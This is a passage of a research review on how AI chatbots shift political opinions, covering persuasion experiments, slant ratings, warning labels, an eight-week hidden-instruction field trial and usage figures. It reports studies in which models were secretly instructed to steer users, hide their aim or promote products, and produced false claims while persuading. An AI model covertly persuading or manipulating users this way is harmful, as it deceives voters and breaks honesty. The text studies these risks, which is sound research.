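The study still can't exclude a small effect. It stopped recruiting early because the chance of finding an effect of default slant had fallen below 20 percent, and a shift of about one percentage point is within its margin of error. It also recorded only support or opposition, so it would miss someone who became slightly less sure of her view. This may partly explain why Potter and colleagues, who used a finer scale, found a shift and this study did not. Most people already have opinions on gun control and immigration, so a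 default slant might have a larger effect on an obscure ballot measure, as the instructed slant did on covenant marriage.

Another part of the paper suggests why default models might persuade so little. Aldahoul and colleagues asked five newer models political questions taken from real ChatGPT conversations. Three language models used as judges rated between 64 and 80 percent of each model's answers as neutral. Their ratings often differed, and because they rated whole answers, they could have missed covert bias. But if most answers don't noticeably favour either side, a three-minute conversation will seldom contain much slant.

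### Models told to persuade

Experiments on open persuasion are much larger and find bigger effects. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers instructed the models to persuade participants of a given position. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

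The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted people's opinions by 11.8 points, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and Grok 3 by 9.1. Conversations were more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, by 41 percent for GPT-4o and 52 percent for GPT-4.5. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

Giving the model information about the participant added only about 0.4 points of persuasion. Telling it to provide a lot of facts and evidence raised the average effect much more, from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion.

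The more persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce more false claims. When told to rely on information, GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift people's opinions by 15.9 points. They also estimated that about 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 percent in the average condition.

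The false claims were not necessarily what persuaded people. When the team told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was not significantly more persuasive. The errors may be a by-product of producing so many claims so quickly. Either way, an answer packed with claims for one side can be very convincing to users, and many of those claims may be wrong.

In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had each participant talk to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a real election. The participants were 2,306 Americans before the 2024 election, and 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 elections, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* and 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*.

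In the United States, the model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. 404 Media reports that the model supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him, while Science in Poland gives 2.3 points, a figure that may apply only to conversations about policy. In Canada and Poland, supporters of opposing candidates moved by up to 10 points, and David Rand, a senior author, said that about one person in ten there changed their voting intention, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). Lin and colleagues report that about a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

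The largest shift came in a further test, with only about 500 people, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics, according to Scientific American. Americans had been hearing about Trump for years, but probably few had a firm opinion on psychedelics, and people with weaker opinions may be easier to persuade. If so, persuasion is a greater concern for ballot measures and local races than for presidential elections.

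The models made inaccurate claims here too, although the researchers had told them to stick to facts. According to the paper's *Peer Review File*, the model supporting Trump was less accurate than the one supporting Harris. The same model could therefore give supporters of different candidates help of different quality, even when its instructions were equivalent.

### Which models persuade best

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven models in two experiments with 19,145 Americans. The issues were a $15 minimum wage and cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants. In August 2025, talking to a model raised support for the tuition policy by 20 percentage points, while a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5.

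The models had an advantage in this comparison because they wrote about 600 words in a typical conversation and could respond to objections. A campaign might still prefer the video, since it can reach people who would never discuss immigration with a chatbot.

In November 2025, the researchers had Grok 4 and three newer models argue against each participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest overall effect (18.7 points), followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8). The order changed with the instructions. "Plain" below means the researchers simply told the model to persuade, and "information" means they told it to use facts, in the same words Hackenburg and colleagues used.

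| Model | Plain | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 was the most persuasive model with the plain instruction and the least persuasive with the other instruction. The margins of error are wide, so Claude's overall lead over GPT-5 is uncertain. The table also gives reason to doubt that more facts always persuade better. Chen and colleagues found that conversations with more sources and numbers did not shift opinions more, while those with more hedging shifted them less. The hedging result would fit the suspicion that a model weakens one side's case by hedging it more heavily. But it is only a correlation, and a model may hedge more because the user is already resisting.

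This ranking measures how well a model argues when told to, not its political bias. A model could argue very well for both sides and still be even-handed when nobody asks it to argue. All four models moved people further towards the liberal position than towards the conservative one. But only opponents of a policy heard the case for it, and only supporters heard the case against it, so the gap may reflect differences between the two groups of listeners.

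*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than elite debaters, a group that included four world champions.

### From the laboratory to a voter with a question

The results on default slant are the most relevant to someone who only wants information. They range from no detectable effect to a shift of about two points. The experiment on obscure topics is also relevant, because its participants mostly asked what something was, but its slanted versions were instructed to answer as radical partisans. Experiments on open persuasion are a poor guide to ordinary use, because a voter who asks what a minimum-wage measure would do does not normally get a model that keeps arguing with her until she changes her mind.

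The larger effects matter more to a user if somebody else controls the chatbot. In the experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, a system prompt alone made models persuasive that had no measurable influence without it. Users usually cannot see the system prompt, so they would have difficulty telling which kind of model they were using.

In all these experiments, researchers chose the subject and paid people to discuss it. British participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, yet they averaged seven, which suggests that many found the conversation interesting. But Hackenburg and colleagues warn that it is unclear how many people would hold long political discussions with a chatbot outside a survey. People who choose to ask about politics may also differ from paid participants. Some will be undecided and easy to influence, while others will want arguments for what they already think.

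Answering the same question twice within minutes can also encourage people to report a change. In the election experiments, participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects may not carry over to real political settings. A comparison group helps only if its members have equal reason to think the researchers expect a change.

The effects of months of use are also hard to predict from a single conversation. Small effects might accumulate if a chatbot repeated the same slant every week, or they might fade as the user heard from friends, newspapers and the other side's campaign. The one-month follow-ups measured the remaining effect of one conversation with a model told to persuade, and nobody has shown that the effect of a default slant would last as long. An eight-week trial with ordinary use comes closer to measuring long-term effects. These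 experiments recorded only opinions and stated intentions, not actual votes.

A change of opinion is also an imperfect measure of harm. A voter may be better off if she changes her mind after learning something true and important. Another may keep her opinion but come away with a false idea of how certain the job losses are. Most of these experiments measured which side people favoured, not what they understood. The finding that default models did not change people's opinions on gun control or taxes is reassuring about their votes, but it doesn't show whether those people ended up better or worse informed.

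## Whether users notice, and whether warnings help

A slanted answer would do less harm if readers recognised the slant and allowed for it. Researchers have tested whether readers do this by asking people to rate the slant of real answers, checking whether people notice it during a task, and warning some of them in advance.

### Asking people to rate real answers

In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models. They showed the answers to 10,007 Americans without naming the models. The raters compared answers head to head and made 180,126 judgments of their slant, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Disagreement on these questions is mostly about values. One was whether the United States should keep the death penalty.

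Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that, on 18 of the 30 questions, both Democrats and Republicans perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a stronger slant than Democrats did, and saw it in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats saw it in those of seven. Democrats had no obvious reason to exaggerate a slant towards their own side, so the result is hard to dismiss as conservative suspicion of technology companies. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's, which had the weakest.

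In a later round from late summer 2025, which Hall describes in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, raters placed Grok furthest to the left, although Elon Musk promotes it as an alternative to "woke" AI. Democrats perceived a left slant in three of the five major models. By contrast, in the 2026 study by Stray and colleagues, Grok 4.1 was the only model with nearly equal approval from both sides. Grok 4.1 may differ from the version rated in 2025, or people may approve of an answer they would call slanted if asked.

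Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave the highest marks for quality to answers that raters had scored as unslanted. This suggests that people don't simply want a chatbot to agree with them, though the unslanted answers may also have been better in other ways.

The researchers also told models to take a neutral stance. Raters then perceived less of a left slant, Republicans especially, and said they were more likely to trust the answers. For example, an answer given without this instruction by one of Alibaba's models called for abolishing the death penalty and didn't mention victims' families or deterrence, while a neutral answer from one of Google's models gave strong arguments for both sides. The neutral answers also used words such as "balance" and "complex" more often. An answer can include such words and still hedge only one side's figures, so the ratings show that the neutral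 answers sounded fairer, but not that they were free of covert bias.

Rating an answer for slant is also much easier than noticing slant in ordinary use, because a rater knows to look for it and has a second answer for comparison. A voter who asks what the minimum-wage measure would do is thinking about pay and jobs, and she sees only one answer.

An average over thousands of raters can also reveal a slant that most of them missed. Suppose 40 of every 100 raters call an answer left-leaning, 15 call it right-leaning and 45 call it neutral. The average rating is left of neutral, and with enough raters that result is statistically certain, yet 60 of every 100 raters did not notice the slant.

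### Noticing slant in the middle of a task

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, exposed people to a biased model while they were doing another task, asking 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest, in two groups, had a writing assistant built on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue to one group that social media is good for society and to the other that it is bad.

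Judges found that 86 percent of the full sentences the assistant suggested supported its assigned side. But only 10 percent of participants who shared the assistant's opinion disagreed that its suggestions were "reasonable and balanced". Among those who held the opposite opinion, 30 percent disagreed and more than half agreed.

The assistant also changed people's opinions. Afterwards, 45 percent of those who had written with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who had written alone. The favourable assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the typical spread of people's answers. The critical assistant shifted them by 0.19 standard deviations in the other direction. Only about a third of those who agreed with the assistant, and a fifth of those who did not, thought it had influenced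 their argument.

The figures for how many participants noticed the bias are rough. "Reasonable and balanced" combines two questions, and a person might find the suggestions reasonable but one-sided. Participants also reported their original opinion only after the task, so someone the assistant had persuaded might have remembered agreeing with it all along. That would exaggerate the difference between the 10 and 30 percent figures. The basic finding still holds, because so few people in either group objected to a very one-sided assistant.

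A shopping experiment also suggests that users often fail to notice when a chatbot is steering them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot, after secretly marking a random fifth of the books for promotion. With the search engine, 22.4 percent chose a promoted book. With a chatbot that tried to persuade them, 61.2 percent did, and the vast majority did not detect the steering. When the chatbot had instructions to hide its intent, fewer than 10 percent detected it. People may be more alert when the subject is politics, so the experiment is only suggestive about political answers.

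Slant may be even harder to notice if it is spread over weeks of conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a field experiment of this kind, in which the chatbot was meant to argue only when doing so would not arouse suspicion.

### Whether noticing protects people

At the end of Fisher and colleagues' experiment with secretly partisan versions of GPT-3.5, participants said whether they thought the model was biased. Among those who had talked to a liberal or conservative version, 54 percent answered "likely yes" or "definitely yes", with no difference between Democrats and Republicans. This is well above the share in the writing experiment, but the question raised the possibility of bias, which would lead some people to suspect any chatbot.

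In the study by Fisher and colleagues, participants who recognised the bias did not shift significantly less than those who missed it, in either the topic task or the budget task. This does not show that awareness is useless, because the study did not randomly assign who would notice. Participants who noticed may have differed from the others in ways that also affected how far they moved.

One such difference is in the conversations themselves. In a hypothetical case, noticing a slant always halves its effect, half of the conversations are subtly slanted, and the other half are blatantly slanted and push harder.

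| Conversation | Share of users who notice | Shift if they don't notice | Shift if they notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 80% | 10 points | 5 points |
| Subtle | 20% | 3 points | 1.5 points |

Of the people who notice the bias, 80% had a blatantly biased conversation, so they move by (0.8 × 5) + (0.2 × 1.5) = 4.3 points on average. Of those who don't notice, 80% had a subtly biased one, and they move by (0.2 × 10) + (0.8 × 3) = 4.4 points on average. A researcher who compared the two groups would find almost no difference, even though noticing halves the effect in both kinds of conversation.

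The comparison can also mislead in the opposite direction, by overstating how much noticing the bias protected people. Participants judged the model after their opinions had shifted, and those who had come to agree with it may have thought its answers were fair. The sample was small, with about 25 people who noticed for each combination of party and slant. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge both the lack of randomisation and the low statistical power. The same caution applies to their finding that Democrats who said they knew more than most people about AI changed their opinions less on conservative topics.

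One experiment gives some further reason to doubt that noticing the lean is enough. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, had 705 Americans check news headlines with chatbots built on GPT-5.1. One chatbot drew on left-leaning outlets and the other on right-leaning ones, and coloured badges showed each source's leaning. Most participants correctly perceived which way their chatbot leaned.

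People mostly followed the chatbots' verdicts anyway. Trust in a headline rose by about one point on a five-point scale when a chatbot correctly called it true, and fell by about as much when a chatbot wrongly called it false. People may have thought that a partisan chatbot could still get a plain fact right, and these chatbots judged at least 80 percent of headlines correctly.

### Experiments with warnings

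A researcher can avoid the problem with Fisher and colleagues' comparison by deciding at random who gets a warning. Any difference between the groups must then come from the warning or from chance.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, did this with 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026. Each participant held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. In three rounds of conversation, GPT-4.1 tried to persuade them of the economists' view, with instructions to stay truthful. Beforehand, some participants saw no message. Others read one of three warnings:

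- AI systems may still be biased, despite efforts to make them balanced.
- Models like ChatGPT learn from material that leans towards the party the participant opposes.
- The same, plus facts linking OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to that party and a photograph of him with one of its leaders.

Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The first warning had no detectable effect. Agreement fell by 0.93 points after the second warning and 0.86 after the third, so those two warnings reduced persuasion by 23 and 28 percent. People who read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more with the model, which suggests they were resisting its case rather than just losing interest.

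*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) found that a broader warning helped. Participants read that language models are not always accurate or balanced, that people can prompt the models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may stress one side of an issue. They then talked to a model instructed to change their minds, which was GPT-4.1 on housing in the first experiment and Grok 4.5 on one of 15 political questions in the second. Across both experiments, with 3,208 Americans, the warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48.1 percent, with a margin of error of about 11 points. Adding which side the model would argue for made no significant difference.

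The estimate that warnings reduced the change by about half is less firm than that margin suggests, because it depends heavily on how the results are averaged. When Orchinik and Rand averaged them in points instead of percentages, the warnings reduced the change by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale. The average change without a warning was 8.4 points, so the reduction was only about a quarter. This comparison is rough because the 2.1-point and 8.4-point averages weight the topics differently.

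*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared two kinds of disclosure in July 2026. A version of GPT-5.6 argued for a policy in conversations with 1,500 British adults, on issues where an earlier experiment had found strong persuasion. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among those who saw no label and 13.1 among those who saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, but only 6.3 among those who also read the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its aim.

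The AI label failed even though nearly 98 percent of those who saw it remembered it. They learned nothing new from it, because at least 98 percent of people in every group, labelled or not, knew they had talked to an AI. This matters for the EU's AI Act, which since August 2, 2026 has required providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system. That rule does not require providers to disclose the system's goal.

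### Why some warnings work and others do not

| What people read | Study | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| The content is AI-generated | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | None detected |
| AI may be biased, though developers try to prevent it | DiGiuseppe and Robison | None detected |
| The model's training material favours the other party | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 23% less |
| The same, plus the chief executive's links to that party | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 28% less |
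| AI can be prompted to persuade and may stress one side | Orchinik and Rand | 46% less |
| This chatbot's instructions to persuade | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | About 50% less |

The studies used different topics and models, so small differences between the percentages mean little. The clearest difference is between the first two messages, which failed, and the rest. The first two tell readers things that most people already know or can easily dismiss. The others give readers a reason to be wary, either because someone may be using the chatbot to change their minds or because it favors the other political side. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have displayed a notice that the AI can make mistakes, which resembles the messages that failed and doesn't mention slant.

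However, a warning's wording may matter less than the user's task. In the experiments where warnings worked, people had stated an opinion and then heard a case against it or for a particular policy, and the warning gave them a reason to argue back. Someone writing a post or choosing a book has no position to defend and judges each suggestion by its usefulness. In the book experiment, "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) cites studies by Gallegos and colleagues and by Williams-Ceci and colleagues as evidence that influence can persist when people know that a text is AI-generated or potentially biased.

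Timing helps to explain why the results of Fisher and colleagues look so different. Their participants answered the question about bias after both tasks. Some may have realised only then that the model was biased, when it was too late to question what it had told them. A warning before the conversation lets people doubt each claim as they read it.

Participants may also guess from a warning that the researchers hope to see resistance, and so report less change than they feel. This could explain part of the effect in all three experiments, but probably not all of it. The message that AI may be biased should have given much the same hint, yet it changed nothing.

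These warnings worked against models instructed to persuade, so they are most relevant to a campaign's chatbot or a company that has secretly instructed its model to take a side. These experiments did not test a warning against default slant. Aldahoul and colleagues' null result for uninstructed models suggests that such a warning would have little persuasion to reduce. A warning about hidden instructions would also be false for a chatbot that has none. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that people may stop responding to a disclosure they see every day.

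### Whether warnings make people discount accurate answers

A warning leaves a voter better informed only if it makes her doubt the slanted parts of an answer more than the sound parts. Suppose she reads an answer that presents a pay rise as fact and job losses as a claim by business groups, though both estimates are correct. If a warning makes her trust the whole answer half as much, she will doubt both estimates and still think the one for the pay rise is more solid. To correct for the slant, she would need to notice the uneven hedging, which a general warning doesn't point out.

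DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment measured this drawback fairly directly, because their model was arguing for the expert view. Without a warning, 34.4 percent of participants gave up their mistaken belief entirely, compared with 22.1 percent after the strongest warning. Some of the six beliefs involve more than economics, and a person can favour buying American goods for reasons that economists don't count. But by the researchers' standard, the warning kept about one person in eight from correcting an error.

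The warnings also worked on members of both parties. Democrats read that the model leaned right and Republicans read that the same model leaned left, with no significant difference in how well the warnings worked. A politician could therefore use a few selected facts about the company behind a chatbot to get supporters to ignore its accurate answers.

Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in people's general trust in AI, which they take as a sign that their warning specifically protects against persuasion. DiGiuseppe and Robison found a small fall in trust, of 0.10 standard deviations, and a larger one in people's willingness to let AI challenge their opinions again. Neither result shows whether warnings make people reject accurate claims, since someone could reject one about housing, for example, and still trust AI in general as much as before. Orchinik and Rand's topics had reasonable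 arguments on both sides, so their experiments could not show whether people resisted weak arguments more than strong ones. They acknowledge that further research should aim to make people more discerning, not just more sceptical.

A fact-checking study by He and colleagues suggests that blanket distrust might most harm people who see a chatbot as politically distant. When a chatbot correctly confirmed a headline that was unwelcome to participants' political side, their trust rose less if they thought the chatbot was politically distant than if they thought it was moderately close. Perceived distance made no difference for false headlines, so it made people less receptive to unwelcome true information without helping them reject falsehoods. The effect was small and appeared only in the first of two experiments. In the second, participants chose their own chatbot, and 89 percent of liberals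 and 64 percent of conservatives picked the one on their side.

Teaching people how models work might improve their judgment more than a warning does, but the evidence so far is thin and comes from outside politics. Fan and colleagues had 274 Americans either play a tutorial in which they took the role of a model in training or watch a video on the history of AI. They then met a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, begged for money without a cause, or recommended a hotel. The tutorial reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42 percent. Among those who paid, people who had taken the tutorial gave more to the charity than those who had watched the video ($72 against $63) and less to the begging chatbot ($43 against $61). These averages leave out people who gave nothing, and a smaller share of the tutorial group gave to the charity at all, so the differences may not reflect better judgment.

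## A field experiment and records of ordinary use

Outside the laboratory, nobody pays people to discuss politics with a chatbot, so a biased one can influence only people who raise the subject or let the chatbot raise it. Its total effect therefore depends on both how often these conversations happen and how persuasive they are.

### Eight weeks with a hidden instruction

In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested what a company could achieve with more discreet persuasion and reported the results in November 2026 in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

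The team built its own chatbot, with web search, voice and other features of commercial products. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2, with Claude Sonnet 5 as an option. The researchers emailed almost 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 of them enrolled. The trial then had four stages:

1. For four weeks, participants got used to the chatbot and earned money for tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. Their trust in it rose slightly over this period.
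2. The researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For one group of 1,422, a hidden instruction told the chatbot to argue against each person's existing view on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions. The other two groups used the chatbot without this instruction.
3. For eight weeks from 5 August 2026, participants talked to the chatbot about whatever they liked and earned $4 for every week with at least ten conversations.
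4. In a final survey, everyone answered three questions about basic income. One of the two groups without the hidden instruction then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, while everyone else chatted about something unrelated. All of them then answered the questions again.

The hidden instruction was for the chatbot to wait until a conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes or poverty, and then add one or two sentences for or against basic income "as a natural continuation, not a lecture". It could do this only once per conversation. A second model deleted closing paragraphs in which the argument seemed forced.

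The researchers chose basic income because they expected opinions on it to be easy to change. American politicians seldom discuss it, so few voters have a firm view, and it is relevant to many everyday questions about work and money. AI companies might also have a motive to promote it, as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

| | Eight weeks of hidden arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
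| Shift towards the chatbot's side, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| The same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Rise in ratings of the chatbot as biased, in standard deviations | 0.12 | 1.28 |

The open conversation shifted opinions about ten times as much as eight weeks of hidden arguments. The margin of error for the hidden arguments' effect runs from zero to 0.069 standard deviations, so the arguments may have had no effect, and a large one is very unlikely. The estimate for the hypothetical vote is less precise and is compatible with a shift of almost 4 points, enough to decide a close referendum.

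Seven weekly surveys during the two-month trial showed no clear sign that small effects built up over time. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks after the trial ended but cancelled it because the initial effect was so small, so the trial provides no evidence on how long the shift lasted.

### Why the hidden arguments had so little effect

After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the group with the hidden instruction. To give the chatbot more chances to bring it up, the researchers then added an economics story to all three groups' daily news digest and gave them a set of suggested topics about money. By the end, 60 percent of the group with the hidden instruction had seen a mention. Basic income came up in about 3.4 percent of that group's conversations.

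A simple calculation separates the effect of rare exposure from the effect of weak arguments. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side by 51 percentage points. This is lower than 60 percent partly because the chatbot sometimes mentioned basic income without arguing its side. If the instruction had no influence on people who never saw the argument, the whole effect must come from those who did:

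effect on people reached = 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

Rare exposure therefore roughly halved the effect. But even people who saw the arguments changed their opinions only about a fifth as much as people who had the open conversation (0.07 compared with 0.36).

The arguments were short, which probably explains part of this. Sentences naming basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Some of the effect may also have faded before the final survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect was 0.14 standard deviations per person reached. Velez and colleagues warn against reading this as cause and effect, because people selected themselves into this group by what they talked about. People whose earlier conversations suggested many openings saw more than twice as many arguments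 as those with few, but their opinions shifted no further.

The models also argued better for one side than for the other, although the instructions for the two sides were symmetrical. With an early draft of the instructions, the chatbot raised basic income in 8 of 40 test conversations when told to argue in favour, and in 2 of 40 when told to argue against. The team revised the wording to narrow this gap, but in the trial participants still saw an average of 3.0 conversations that mentioned basic income if the chatbot was in favour and 1.8 if it was against. Arguments against often began by acknowledging the policy's benefits, while arguments in favour often left out its drawbacks.

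Matched requests are designed to detect this kind of unequal treatment, which may have affected opinions here. The estimated shift was 0.057 standard deviations among people whom the chatbot argued towards basic income and 0.022 among those it argued away from it. The open conversation moved supporters of basic income further than it moved opponents, so supporters were not harder to persuade in general. But the margins of error are wide enough that the difference between 0.057 and 0.022 could be due to chance.

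### Whether participants noticed

At the end of the trial, participants whose chatbot had the hidden instruction rated it as slightly more biased than the control group rated theirs. The difference was 0.12 points on a five-point scale, equivalent to about one person in eight giving a rating one point higher. These participants were also slightly more likely to say the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Their trust in it and the number of messages they sent did not detectably change.

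Velez and colleagues conclude that a company that tried this would risk losing customers. The risk seems modest, since so few people's ratings changed, but it would grow if the company pushed harder. The single open conversation raised perceived bias ten times as much. The researchers also note that hidden persuasion has to appear in the chatbot's text, so outsiders who regularly send it the same prompts could notice when the answers change. This method would best detect a sudden change of instructions, because a slant present from the start would leave no earlier answers to compare.

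### A passing remark and a slanted answer

Some features of the trial made persuasion easier than usual. Participants were paid to keep talking, the suggested topics created openings for persuasion, and few had strong views on the subject. The effect would probably be smaller on abortion or a presidential race.

Other features of the experiment made persuasion harder. The instruction was mild, and the researchers did not train the models to be more persuasive or supply them with biased sources. Participants had used the chatbot for only a month before the arguments began. They also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material, which could have made them wary, as warnings did in other experiments. Participants were more politically engaged than the average voter, and engaged people may be harder to persuade.

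The trial's most important limit for people who ask political questions is that it tested remarks about a subject the user had not raised. Someone who asked how to save for a car might get two sentences about basic income, which she could ignore because they had nothing to do with her decision. But a voter who asks what the minimum-wage measure on her ballot would do gets an answer entirely about the measure, at the moment she wants to decide. If the chatbot consistently slants its answers on that measure, everyone who asks about it is exposed, and nothing seems out of place because the answer stays on topic.

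A preliminary test in the same project comes closer to this situation. In July 2026, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For half of them, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health and not to mention any harms unless asked. It also steered web searches towards evidence of benefits. For the rest, it gave a balanced account.

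Compared with the balanced version, the slanted one shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the effect of the main trial. This shift fell to about 0.10 after three weeks and was no longer detectable after nine. People given the slanted version were also less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful, and a smaller difference of about 0.1 standard deviations remained eight weeks later.

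This test has the right comparison for measuring slant, because both groups discussed the same subject and only the balance of the answers differed. But the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance, and they told participants what to discuss. They also instructed the chatbot to be far more one-sided than mainstream chatbots usually are. In the laboratory, models without instructions to take a side had little or no detectable effect on opinions, so 0.17 is better read as an estimate for a deliberately slanted chatbot.

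### How often people ask about politics

Records of real conversations can show how many people could receive a slanted political answer. The best public figures come from Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude from the last week of September 2026, six weeks before the midterm elections. According to EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026), the sample was random and covered only Claude's consumer version.

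Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) adds figures for Election Day. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude*, an independent analysis, covers April and May 2026.

| Source and period | What counts | Share of US Claude conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Free Systems, April–May | Mainly about politics and public records | about 0.5% |
| Anthropic, 21–27 September | Touches on politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% |
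| Anthropic, 21–27 September | Elections or voting | 0.51% |
| Anthropic, 21–27 September | Whom or what to vote for | about 0.01% |
| Anthropic, Election Day | Touches on politics, broadly defined | about 10% |
| Anthropic, Election Day | Elections or voting | more than 5% |

The figures in the first two rows differ by a factor of more than ten, mainly because they count different things. Free Systems counted conversations whose main subject was politics or public records. Anthropic's broad figure also includes people following the news, researching public policy or working out how to use government services.

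Requests for a voting recommendation were very rare in September. EconoTimes notes that 0.01 percent is the upper end of Anthropic's margin of error, so the sample probably contained fewer than 25 such requests. Similarly, Free Systems found that only 3 percent of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation of any kind, while nearly half ended in an explanation. The two results are not fully independent, because both rely on Anthropic's own classification of its users' conversations.

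Political use rises around elections. Eight states in the Free Systems data held primary elections in May, and the share of conversations there that were political rose from about 0.4 percent in April to 0.5 percent in May. The share hardly changed in 22 states with later primaries. Free Systems estimates from this comparison that a primary increased political use by about 20 percent. The estimate is probably too low, because Google searches about primaries in the eight states were already rising in April, the baseline month.

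The increase in November was much larger. The share of conversations about elections or voting was about ten times as high on Election Day as in late September. Most people still wanted information, such as how to register or where candidates stood. But Anthropic reports that people asking about judicial races or ballot measures were much more likely to ask for help weighing their options or choosing. A sample from an ordinary week therefore poorly represents the days when answers can most directly affect votes.

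*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which examines several collections of conversations, finds that people ask about wars, taxes, courts and public services as well as elections. Information seeking, writing and document processing made up 89.5 percent of users' political messages. People could therefore encounter slant in a draft letter or a summary of a government report, when they may be thinking more about the task than its politics.

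### Why a small share can mean many people

The share of conversations about politics can be much smaller than the share of people who ask about politics, and the two are easily confused. Suppose 1,000 people each have 200 conversations with a chatbot in a month, mostly about work, and 300 of them ask one question about the election. Election questions make up 300 of 200,000 conversations, or 0.15 percent, although 30 percent of the people asked one. If people start using chatbots more for other things, the political share of conversations falls even if the number of voters asking about politics stays the same.

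A single conversation could also influence a person's votes across a whole ballot. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes Robert Siebelink, a California Democrat who had to choose among 61 candidates for governor as well as candidates in less prominent races. He uploaded his ballot to Claude and asked which candidates best matched his values. That might count as only one conversation in Anthropic's data.

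The conversion can also greatly overestimate the number of people if a few enthusiasts asked about the election every day. Surveys avoid both problems by asking people directly, although people may misremember or prefer not to admit what they did.

The Pew Research Center found in June 2026 that about half of American adults use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, and about a quarter use them daily. Roughly four in ten adults use them to search for information, according to States United's *AI and Elections*. Those figures cover all subjects, while Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* cites surveys in which 10 to 15 percent of Americans use chatbots to learn about elections.

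Britain had reached a similar level two years earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute surveyed people after the 2024 general election, and 32 percent of chatbot users said they had used one to look for information relevant to their vote. That is equivalent to 13 percent of eligible voters.

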